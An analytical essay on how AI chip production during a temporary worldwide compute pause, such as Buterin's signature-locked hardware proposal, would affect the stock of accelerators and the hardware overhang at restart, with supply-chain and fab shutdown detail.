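# AI chip production during a compute pause and the hardware overhang at restart

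## Compute pauses, the AI chip supply chain and the meaning of hardware overhang

A compute pause is a temporary, enforced limit on the use of large-scale AI computing. Compute, the computing power available for AI, comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Data centers run these chips by the thousand. The case for a pause is that if AI systems began to look dangerous, governments could slow their development by limiting compute, and people could use the months gained for safety research and defenses.

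A compute pause restricts the use of machines that already exist, but industry produces more of them every week. It is not obvious what chip factories should do if AI computing halts for a year or two. They could keep producing and stockpile the chips, stand idle, or switch to making chips for other products. The choice affects how much computing power is available when the pause ends, and so how fast AI development could move afterwards.

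Training is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Software progress means better algorithms, data and methods that get more capability from the same compute. In principle, it can continue while the stock of hardware stays the same.

### Buterin's soft pause

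Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made the idea concrete in *d/acc*. A year earlier, he had argued for speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Critics in the AI safety community replied that human-level AI might be only three years away, which left too little time to build the defenses, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work. In the January 2025 essay, Buterin responds that he would first make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the damage it does. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would turn to a hardware pause. The aim would be a standing capability to cut the compute available worldwide by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

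Buterin mentions simpler methods, such as registering hardware and verifying its location, but develops a cryptographic one. Makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would fit each machine with a trusted chip, which would stop the machine unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signing bodies could only let all the machines in the world run for another week or none of them, and no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would leave out consumer laptops. A 90 to 99 percent cut in compute does not require including them, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to create strong pressure against doing so.

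Buterin does not say whether factories would keep making chips once the signatures stopped and the pause began. His lock is built into hardware during manufacture, so factories would have to run before any pause for long enough that locked machines made up most of the world's stock. Production during the pause matters because the lock is all-or-nothing. Accelerators made in that period would also be locked, and would stay unusable until the three bodies started signing again. All the locked machines, old and new, could then come back within a week, and the lock itself offers no way to bring them back in stages.

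He does call the measure a temporary stopgap because, he says, what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. That forecast presumably depends on someone continuing to make better chips.

### Three kinds of pause

Buterin describes a near-total shutdown. Much milder measures could also count as a pause, and they would affect the chip market very differently.

If governments banned only the largest training runs, all other AI computing would continue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This unit counts accelerators by their processing power relative to one Nvidia H100. Over that year, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute had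 gone to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, the final runs took less than a quarter of the company's compute, and a training ban would leave more than three quarters in use.

Even the freed quarter would probably not sit idle for long. AI companies have been rationing access to their models because they don't have enough chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on features the company held back because it lacked the compute. Chips that can no longer be used for training could serve those customers, so chip orders might hardly fall, at least in the first year. The effect of a longer ban is harder to judge, since some of the demand for chips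 depends on the expectation of better models to run on them.

Under a cap on total compute in use, governments would instead set a ceiling on the accelerators that may run for any AI purpose. Once the world reached it, a new accelerator could run only if an older one was switched off. Orders would shrink to replacements and any chips owners chose to store for later. Owners would have some reason to replace chips, because leading chips gain roughly 40 percent in energy efficiency each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The effect of the cap would also depend heavily on how regulators defined the ceiling. If they counted chips, owners could increase their compute by replacing old chips with new ones, but if they counted processing power, replacement would save only electricity and space. A ceiling set as a percentage of the world's stock would rise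 whenever factories added to that stock, and Buterin's figure of 90 to 99 percent has the same ambiguity.

During a near-total shutdown, hardly anyone could use a new accelerator, so the only reason to buy one would be to bet on the restart. That is not obviously a good bet. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at release at $34,000 and finds that performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same computing power costs about 40 percent less after two years, so a patient buyer would wait. If the factories stop, buying early becomes the better choice, because no newer and cheaper chips are coming and existing ones will be scarce at the restart. Private stockpiling therefore depends on whether buyers expect the factories to keep running and when they expect the shutdown to end.

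The effect of a pause on chip production also depends on how many countries it covers. In March 2026, with export rules for China unsettled, Nvidia moved capacity at its manufacturer from the H200, which it had meant to sell in China, to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which American firms had confirmed orders. CNAS cites the episode to show that chips for China and chips for the United States compete for the same capacity. It also suggests that a pause in one country would have very little effect on production as long as buyers elsewhere are short of chips, but a worldwide shutdown would leave no such buyers.

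### Hardware overhang, stock and flow

Hardware overhang is existing compute that nobody is using for AI development and that could abruptly speed up development once the rules allow it. Its size depends on the stock of accelerators, which is all those in existence on a given day, and the flow, which is the number of new ones that factories add each year.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and a shutdown takes 90 of them out of use. If the factories stop on the same day, the restart brings the world from 10 units back to 100, which is a tenfold jump from the level of the pause but no more than people had before it. If the factories keep running and add another 100 units, the restart brings 200, twice what anyone had ever worked with. The choice about production decides only the difference between those two cases. More generally, let S be the stock when the pause begins, a the share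 of it that the pause takes out of AI development, F the average yearly flow, T the length of the pause in years, and R the chips that fail or become useless in the meantime. If none of the new chips go into AI development, the overhang at restart is

aS + FT − R.

A halt in production sets F to zero and leaves aS unchanged. R is probably small over one or two years. Epoch AI finds that leading accelerators are used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release, so most stored chips would still be useful when they came out of storage.

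The overhang, on this definition, includes accelerators already in use as well as chips in storage. Under a ban on large training runs, new accelerators would go straight into inference and earn money there, and their owners could switch them to training when the ban ended. The mildest kind of pause might therefore leave the largest overhang, since it gives nobody a commercial reason to slow chip production. Not all of that hardware would be available for training at once, because inference customers would still need some of it.

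Chips in storage raise the opposite problem, because they add to the compute developers can use only as fast as data centers can install and power them. An accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a million of them need about a gigawatt, before counting cooling and other equipment. For comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The flow of new chips is large by comparison. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. One quarter's shipments of a single product line therefore equaled roughly an eighth of the January stock.

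Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold pace held, a single year's new chips would carry more computing power than all the chips sold before them. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

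### How an accelerator gets made

The flow comes from a long chain of specialized firms and can grow only as fast as the slowest of them. In 2024 and 2025, electric power for data centers was usually the main limit on new AI computing. CNAS argues that chip production became the tightest limit in 2026. Judging by the state of the chain in late 2026, a pause would therefore interrupt an industry that is running at full capacity and still can't meet demand.

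**Design.** Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei are the main designers of AI chips. Together they had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66 percent of the computing power, and Google came second. Most of the five own no chip factories and send their designs to a manufacturer. Design work could therefore continue during a halt in production, and the first chips made after a restart could be different models from those made before the halt.

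**Lithography tools.** A fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, needs machines that print circuit patterns with features smaller than a virus. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes them. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that C.C. Wei, chief executive of the chip manufacturer TSMC, told a news conference in June that his company was short of equipment for advanced chips and that the toolmakers blamed shortages of components from their own suppliers.

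**Logic wafers.** The logic die does an accelerator's calculations. A fab builds many dies on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts them apart. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips and nearly all the leading accelerators, mostly in Taiwan.

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and the latest accelerators use TSMC's 3-nanometer process. TSMC was using about 70 percent of its 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 it has used close to 100 percent, and at times more, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028. They have also reserved all the output of a fourth Arizona fab, whose construction had not begun when CNAS published its report in May. A new fab takes two to four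 years to build, sometimes longer.

The shortage has lasted longer than TSMC's management expected in the spring. In April Wei thought supply would catch up with demand in 2027. Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (roughly, "no sign at all of slowing chip demand"), reports from the October earnings call that the company by then expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. Wei sounded less sure that same day in the account by Zheng (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高* ("TSMC's quarterly profit hits a new high"). Customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

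TSMC's expansion is larger than any it has attempted before. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call"), lists capital spending of $60 to $64 billion for 2026 and nearly 25 construction projects around the world. A second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and TSMC has added another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028. If a pause began in 2027, many of these projects would be half built.

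TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by roughly 5 to 9 percent a year, according to Park, while the computing power of accelerators sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Part of the difference comes from better performance per chip, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 1.6-fold a year. The rest has to come from more chips, which AI companies got largely by outbidding phone makers and other customers for places on existing production lines. They cannot do this indefinitely, because high-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, already brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 21 percent for smartphones. The growth rates of the last few years may therefore overstate what the factories could add during a pause, even if they ran throughout.

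The most advanced chip production lines were still short of capacity in September. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple took most of the advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit had recently won a larger share of the 3-nanometer lines.

**High-bandwidth memory.** An accelerator can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked ordinary memory dies, right beside the logic die. HBM is the most expensive component of the accelerator. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They are the survivors of more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s, after repeated cycles of shortage, overbuilding and bankruptcy. They lost money on memory in 2023, so they cut investment in new fabs that year and the next, just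 before demand rose sharply.

Epoch AI considers HBM perhaps the tightest constraint on accelerators in late 2025. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard memory, so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and AI now accounts for most of the demand. New memory fabs take years to come online, and SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

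**Advanced packaging.** The memory makers ship their HBM to TSMC, which joins it to the logic dies on a common base using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nearly every major accelerator goes through this process. Packaging was the tightest constraint in the supply chain in 2023, but TSMC then expanded capacity, and in May CNAS cited SemiAnalysis's description of it as "tight but easing". Even then, a shortage of CoWoS capacity had reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million.

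The easing does not seem to have lasted. In July Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In late October Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited supply-chain reports, unconfirmed by TSMC, that the company might raise its packaging prices by up to 20%.

AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese press report, says TSMC's CoWoS packaging output will reach an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that the company plans for 260,000 by 2028. A trade press article, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), reports talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027. These figures are market estimates, more reliable for the direction of growth than for exact numbers. The same article gives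 lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging tools. Building a fab takes much longer, so after a long halt packaging might recover sooner than logic or memory production could grow.

HBM and advanced packaging are also the steps where the supply chain becomes specific to AI. The 3-nanometer lines also make phone chips, and the memory fabs supply almost every device with a processor, but raw HBM has only a handful of legitimate buyers worldwide, all of them designers of accelerators and similar high-performance chips. Governments that wanted fewer accelerators could in principle restrict either step without closing any phone-chip lines, although something would still have to be done with wafers already in production.

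**Server assembly.** Manufacturers mount finished accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, more memory, networking chips and cooling, then build the boards into racks for data centers. Taiwanese companies such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron do much of this work, and Wei named both in June among the firms behind Taiwan's AI industry. CNAS expects ordinary processors to run short as AI agents take on more tasks that need them, such as browsing the web. A stockpile of accelerators without the matching processors and memory would take longer to turn into working compute.

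Huawei's accelerators come from a separate manufacturing chain in China, which developed after American export controls cut the company off from TSMC. They made up roughly 6 percent of the accelerators sold in 2025. A halt at TSMC would not stop their production, so a worldwide halt would also need China's agreement.

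## Keeping the factories running and the growth of an unused stock

Chip factories mostly work to order, as TSMC does with accelerators. If orders stopped, production would stop some months later, even without a government ban. The size of an unused stock therefore depends first on who would pay for chips that may sit in a warehouse.

### Who would keep ordering

AI chips have few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Most chip orders would therefore depend on what those five companies expected of a pause.

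If the pause were short and had a known end, chip buyers would probably keep buying. At the recent rate of price decline for AI chips, the same computing power costs about 13 percent less after six months, so a buyer who takes delivery six months too early loses roughly that much. Canceling could be worse, because a buyer who gave up its place in the queue for a six-month pause might wait much longer than six months to get it back. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling in the next fiscal year. Nvidia expected to grow only about 70 percent because it could not get enough supply, and it thought the shortage would last at least until the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028.

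Inference permitted during the pause would also support chip orders. Kress said that every cloud provider Nvidia supplies was fully using its Nvidia chips, and that the cloud industry had a backlog of more than $2 trillion in signed business.

It is less clear who would finance the purchases after the first year of a pause. By Nvidia's count, venture investors put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and roughly 70 percent of such money goes to compute. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of the five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep buying at the same pace. Much of this money is a bet on better models, and investors might withdraw it if a pause kept those models from arriving.

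A government could buy the chips. The closest current example is what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, its sales to national projects, mostly through regional cloud companies. These sales more than tripled in the year to July 2026. But those customers want to use the chips. A state that bought chips to store them would need a different motive, such as fear that a rival was doing the same or a wish to keep the factories in working order.

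The cost of keeping production going would depend on the price the government could negotiate. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8 percent, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. A government that paid only that cost would need nearly $120 billion a year to keep Nvidia's production at its current level. At market prices, it would need more than $460 billion a year.

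### When orders collapse

A long or open-ended pause removes most of the reasons to buy chips. While the factories run, chip prices fall, so buying early loses more money the longer the pause lasts. An owner who does not know when the pause will end cannot calculate this loss, and lenders would have the same difficulty valuing the chips as collateral.

American export controls on China offer a small-scale test, since they closed one market to chips that Nvidia had already made for it. In April 2025 new rules blocked the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down that the rules left 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s unsold, and it assumes that more than half of these were produced in March and April, up to the restriction. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that November, Kress said that sizable orders from China had not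 materialized.

Nvidia nevertheless built up another stock, which reached about 700,000 H200s by the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. It probably meant to sell them in China once the US government allowed it. By March 2026, as described earlier, the company had moved manufacturing capacity away from the H200. A rich company will apparently hold a large stock for a market it expects to reopen, but only for a while. This was a milder test than a worldwide shutdown would be, because Nvidia could still sell everything else it made to buyers in other countries.

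### Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers

Contracts could keep production going after demand had fallen. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's commitments at $390 billion in November 2026, or $540 billion including other promises to suppliers and customers. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* ("Nvidia doubles revenue and profit"), identifies the $390 billion as supply commitments. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* gave $279 billion for supply and capacity a quarter earlier, so these commitments rose by about 40 percent in three months.

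At $29 billion a quarter, $390 billion would cover more than three years of Nvidia's production costs. If those costs grew by 70 percent a year, in line with the company's revenue forecast, it would cover about two years. In August, when the total was smaller, Kress said its biggest parts fell in the first three years.

Some of the money pays for capacity that has not been built yet. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes Nvidia's billion-dollar deals with six suppliers for chip testing, advanced packaging, optical parts and substrates (the boards that packaged chips sit on). The new capacity should arrive in 2027 and 2028. In November, Nvidia announced further substrate agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

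These contracts bind Nvidia to its suppliers but do not oblige anyone to buy the finished chips. Nvidia has also taken on risk from its customers. According to GfxSpeak, it has promised up to $105 billion in credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio. It also guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum income through take-or-pay deals, under which it pays for computing capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI labs that need its financial backing. In a near-total shutdown, it would owe money to suppliers just as some of its customers became unable to pay.

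I doubt that the commitments would keep the lines running for two years in that situation. A supplier with other customers might rather collect a cancellation fee than make chips that nobody wants, and many supply contracts excuse both sides if a government makes it illegal to fulfill them. The $390 billion would probably slow the decline, because suppliers would have a claim to payment and Nvidia would have a reason to take finished chips it has to pay for anyway.

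### How fast the stock would grow

Suppose that output, measured in computing power, grows at a steady rate g, and that no chips retire. Let F₀ be yearly output on the day the pause begins. The stock on that day is the sum of all past output, which for steady exponential growth comes to

S₀ = F₀ / g.

The 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds means doubling every nine months, so g is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.75, or 0.924 a year. The starting stock is then 1.08 times yearly output, or about 13 months of production at the current pace.

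After a pause of T years, the stock depends on what the factories did:

- If output keeps growing, the stock is S₀ × e^(gT).
- If output stays at its starting level, the stock is S₀ × (1 + gT).
- If factories only finish their work in progress, worth w years of output, the stock is S₀ × (1 + gw).

The table uses a w of about five months. Its last two columns show how much usable compute would rise on the day a two-year pause ended, compared with its level during the pause.

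| Production during the pause | Stock after one year (start = 1) | Stock after two years | Rise when a 90% cut ends | Rise when a 99% cut ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing | 2.5 | 6.3 | 63-fold | 635-fold |
| Same number of chips, better designs | 2.2 | 4.1 | 41-fold | 407-fold |
| Computing power of output frozen | 1.9 | 2.8 | 28-fold | 285-fold |
| Work in progress only | 1.4 | 1.4 | 14-fold | 139-fold |
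| No new chips | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The second row is there because "frozen output" can mean a fixed number of chips or a fixed amount of new computing power each year. Performance per chip has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, so a factory that makes the same number of chips every year adds more computing power than it did the year before. A government that froze the number of wafers would have a stock of 4.1 after two years, when it may have expected 2.8.

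The table also shows how far hardware falls behind the path it would have followed without a pause. If output keeps growing, the chips exist on schedule and the pause only delays their use. Freezing the computing power of output leaves the stock three and a half months behind after one year and ten months behind after two. If factories only finish their work in progress, the stock ends a two-year pause about 20 months behind.

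The effect of a freeze keeps growing after it ends, because the factories have not expanded in the meantime. If output resumed growing at the old rate as soon as a two-year freeze ended, then a year later the stock would be 17 months behind where it would have been without the freeze, and the gap would eventually approach two years.

Which row applies depends mostly on demand. Output could plausibly keep growing under a ban on large training runs. In a near-total shutdown, growth would require somebody to pay for new fabs and packaging lines whose chips hardly anyone could use. I think even frozen output is optimistic in that case without heavy state buying.

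### How well the model fits

A nine-month doubling time may be too short for the next two years, even without a pause. Nvidia's forecast of 70 percent revenue growth, combined with the historical improvement in performance per dollar, implies that the computing power it sells will grow about 2.2-fold, or slightly less after adjusting for its planned price increases. With 2.2-fold growth, the stock after two years would be about 5.6 times its starting level instead of 6.3.

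The starting stock also needs checking, because the formula derives it from the growth rate. Epoch AI estimated the stock at 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. For a stock of that size, the formula implies output of about 14 million a year at the time, and about 6 million in the third quarter of 2026. Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million in that quarter, a third of the implied total, while all the companies other than Nvidia had together supplied about a third of the computing power through 2025. Either Google's share has grown very quickly or total output is somewhat higher than the formula implies.

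The formula also seems slightly off, because it assumes that output always grew at today's rate, whereas Epoch AI found roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Faster past growth means there are fewer old chips relative to current output. If I assume sixfold growth before 2024 and 2.5-fold growth afterwards, the stock at the end of 2025 is almost exactly one year's output, about 8 percent less than the formula gives. After a two-year pause, the results become 6.8 with continued growth, 3.0 with frozen output and 1.4 with work in progress only.

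A larger error would not change the order of the cases. If yearly output were 25 percent higher than the formula implies for a given stock, the three figures would be 7.7, 3.3 and 1.5. The figures would be lower if the true stock were well above 15 million, which is consistent with Epoch AI's wording.

The assumption of five months' work in progress looks reasonable. Nvidia held $32 billion of inventory at the end of July 2026, or about four months of its production costs at that quarter's rate. That figure excludes wafers that TSMC has not yet delivered but includes some parts that Nvidia has not yet started to use. Output has been rising, so the wafers in the pipeline represent more computing power than the last five months' sales, which would raise the result from 1.4 towards 1.5.

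Ignoring retirements matters most when the factories stop. About 15 percent of the starting stock would pass four years of age during a two-year pause. Losing all those chips would barely change a stock of 6.3, but it would cancel more than a third of the gain from finishing the work in progress.

A stock of 15 million H100-equivalents growing at Epoch AI's rate would reach about 38 million by the start of 2027. After a two-year pause starting then, the stock would be about 240 million if output kept growing, 110 million if output stayed constant, and 50 million if factories only finished chips already in production. These figures are extrapolated from a January 2026 estimate, and I would trust the ratios between them more than the totals.

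### Lifting the cut

Ending Buterin's proposed cut of 90 to 99 percent multiplies usable compute by 10 to 100 even with no new chips, and new production multiplies this again. In general, if the stock has grown by a factor M and the pause took out a share a of the starting compute, the rise at restart is

M / (1 − a).

With a 90 percent cut and two years of continued growth, that is 6.3 divided by 0.1, or 63.

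After a 99 percent cut in compute, the decision about chip production affects the rise at restart less than the cut itself does. The rise would be 635-fold if production kept growing, the most permissive case, and 139-fold if factories finished only their work in progress, a difference of a factor of 4.6. No change at the factories can bring the rise below 100-fold. Only a gradual release of the existing chips could do that.

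A government worried about sudden change would look at the last two columns of the table, while one worried about amounts of compute nobody has worked with before would look at the stock columns.

### What limits the use of stored chips

The table counts every chip as usable on the day the pause ends. That is roughly right for accelerators that were running when the pause began, provided their owners maintained the data centers. But a new accelerator in storage first needs a building, a power supply and a lot of other equipment.

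On the August call, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said that customers now had to secure land, power and building shells first, often two or three years ahead. Under the company's plans for a site in Portsmouth, Ohio, an initial 4.25 gigawatts would supply roughly 1.5 million GPUs, at about 2.8 kilowatts each including cooling and other overhead. At that rate, a million stored chips would need about two and a half times the power of New Carlisle, Amazon's site for Anthropic, which has about 1.1 gigawatts and is one of the largest AI data centers in the world.

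Newer chips do more computing per watt. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the power needed to run the whole stock grows about 1.8-fold a year, or 3.2-fold in two years. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that AI compute was drawing tens of gigawatts. If the stock drew 20 gigawatts at the start of a two-year pause and the factories kept growing, running all of it at the end would take about 65 gigawatts.

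At Nvidia's rate of sales last quarter, adding the other 45 gigawatts would take nearly three years. The company puts its revenue at about $25 billion per gigawatt for its Blackwell systems and $40 billion for the newer Vera Rubin. Its data center revenue last quarter was $107.6 billion, about $20 billion of it from Vera Rubin, which corresponds to roughly 4 gigawatts.

Construction has kept up with chip production so far. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But those sites were already under way when their chips arrived, and builders would have much less reason to start new ones during a shutdown.

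If nobody added any power during a two-year pause, owners would use the existing supply to run their newest chips and leave the rest switched off. By my calculation, usable compute would then reach about 2.8 times its starting level if chip output kept growing, 2.1 times if output were frozen and 1.3 times if factories only finished work in progress. With unlimited power, the multiples would be 6.3, 2.8 and 1.4. A shortage of power would therefore cut the difference between the most and least permissive production policies from 4.6-fold to about 2.2-fold, at least in the first months. The unpowered chips could still come into use as new sites opened.

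**Servers and networking.** A stockpile of bare accelerators lacks the servers, network equipment, optical links, cooling and power systems that account for much of the cost of a data center. Epoch AI values the parts in one H200 package at $3,480. New Carlisle has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. These costs include what Amazon pays for chips above the cost of making them. Huang put the cost of a data center at about $60 billion per gigawatt, including about $40 billion for Nvidia's own computing and networking equipment.

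Whoever pays for a stockpile could store complete racks instead of packages. Racks would be much quicker to install, but they cost more, take up more space and tie the accelerators to processors and network equipment from the year they were built.

A stored chip has to compete for power with every newer one. Epoch AI finds that work per watt has improved by an average of 40 percent a year over the long run, so a chip stored for two years does about half as much work per watt as a new one. Nvidia advertises a much larger gain for Vera Rubin, 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation, but that is presumably for the tasks that suit it best. While power is short, owners would install the newest chips first, and some of the oldest might never leave storage.

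The H200s may be an early example of stored chips losing value. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia shipped some of them to China under license. They brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue and, Kress said, lowered its gross margin. Export politics also held down those sales, so the case is only weak evidence of how fast stored chips lose value.

Aging would affect a stock built up during continued growth less, because most of it would be new. After two years, about 60 percent of its computing power would come from chips made in the second year and only 16 percent from chips that existed at the start.

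All of these limits weaken if companies keep installing hardware during the pause. Under Buterin's scheme, operators could install new, locked machines in powered buildings as they were made, and the machines could start running once the signatures resumed. The rise in available compute in the first weeks after a restart may therefore depend as much on whether construction continued during the pause as on whether chip production did.

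## Idling the factories and starting them again

Chip companies run their fabs day and night, and a stopped fab can take weeks or months to return to full production. The delay depends mostly on how many of the building's systems stayed on during the shutdown and whether the people who know the machines still work there.

One reason fabs run continuously is that their machines lose value whether or not they work. By an old industry rule of thumb, critical machines should stand idle no more than about 10 percent of the time. The other reason is that control software in many fabs keeps adjusting each machine based on the wafers it has just processed. *A new CP-approach for a parallel machine scheduling problem with time constraints* (2019) explains that if a machine goes too long without processing a given family of products, engineers have to do a qualification run, usually a slow one, before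 the machine may process that family again.

### Wafers in the line

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same kinds of machine many times, because a separate machine for every step would cost too much. Wafers therefore spend much of their time in queues. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times*, a 2022 doctoral thesis, reports that half of the products at Bosch's chip plant in Reutlingen, Germany, spent more than 70 percent of their wafer fabrication time waiting.

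The length of the wait depends on how busy the machines are. In the textbook model of a single machine with random arrivals and random processing times, the average wait, as a multiple of the average processing time, is

u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. The wait is 2.3 processing times at 70 percent, 5.7 at 85 percent and 19 at 95 percent. Real fabs are more complicated, but Chance and Robinson (2000), in *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples*, describe the same pattern. In most fabs, the time from start to finish begins to climb quickly above a load of about 85 percent. (Companies usually measure utilization against a planned capacity that allows for this, so a fab can report 100 percent while its machines still have some slack.)

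The number of wafers inside a fab equals the number that enter each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one stays. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 400,000 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, about 400,000 wafers are in production at any moment if each takes three months, and about 670,000 if each takes five. South Korea's industry minister says in Asia Economy's *Kim Junggwan* that wafer processing takes more than five months, but he was talking about Samsung and arguing against a strike, and TSMC's logic wafers may well take less.

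Epoch AI assumes that testing, packaging and assembly take another ten weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, between a finished wafer and the sale of an accelerator. The whole process therefore takes between five and a little over seven months. If a government let factories finish everything they had started, new accelerators would keep arriving for about half a year, and the world's stock would end at 1.4 to 1.6 times its starting level. The earlier estimate of 1.4 is at the low end of that range.

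### Stopping a fab step by step

In May 2026, Samsung prepared to stop production because its union planned an 18-day strike. A week ahead, the company began a warm-down, slowing lines gradually so that temperatures and pressures inside the machines would not change abruptly. Samsung cut the supply of new wafers to some lines by about 30 percent, according to Financial News (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike* reports that it also put lithography, etching and cleaning machines on standby. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026) adds that staff removed around 15,000 wafer storage pods from the automated transport system at memory lines in Pyeongtaek, the company's largest chip site. The union called off the strike the evening before it was due to start, so it is unknown how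 well the preparations would have worked.

The first step in any orderly stop is to feed no new wafers into the line. The factory finishes the wafers already in the line over the following months, so none spoil. A government that wanted production to end sooner would have to decide what to do with the unfinished wafers.

Those wafers cannot stop at just any step, because engineers set time limits between some steps. INFICON's *Managing Time Constraints between Process Steps in Wafer Fabs* gives the example of a baking step that has to follow a cleaning step within a fixed window. If a batch misses the window, its surface may oxidize or pick up contamination. *Production Scheduling with Queue-time Constraints*, by Cho, Park and colleagues, lists the results as rework, scrap and longer production times. In an orderly stop, engineers therefore hold each batch before a time-limited series of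 steps or finish the series first.

It is less clear how long a half-finished wafer can wait at a safe point. Samsung evidently thought 18 days was manageable for at least part of its production. No company seems to have published results for wafers that waited a year or more, and after two years some of the products might no longer be worth finishing. A ban on starting new wafers would therefore waste much less than a ban on all processing, but finishing the wafers already in production would add about half a year of output to the stock of chips.

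A fab still needs staff after its wafers have been removed or stored. NXP, which makes chips for cars and industry, published an unusually detailed account after a winter storm shut its two fabs in Austin, Texas, in February 2021. Its clean rooms have to stay within one degree of their target temperature. Large tanks of chemicals and gases need constant supervision, and about 20 people stayed at each site around the clock during the shutdown. Even a power interruption of a fraction of a second requires a full recheck of equipment and product. Lee's *Power Outage at Samsung Electronics Hwaseong Plant* describes a power cut of a minute or two in South Korea that stopped production lines for about two days.

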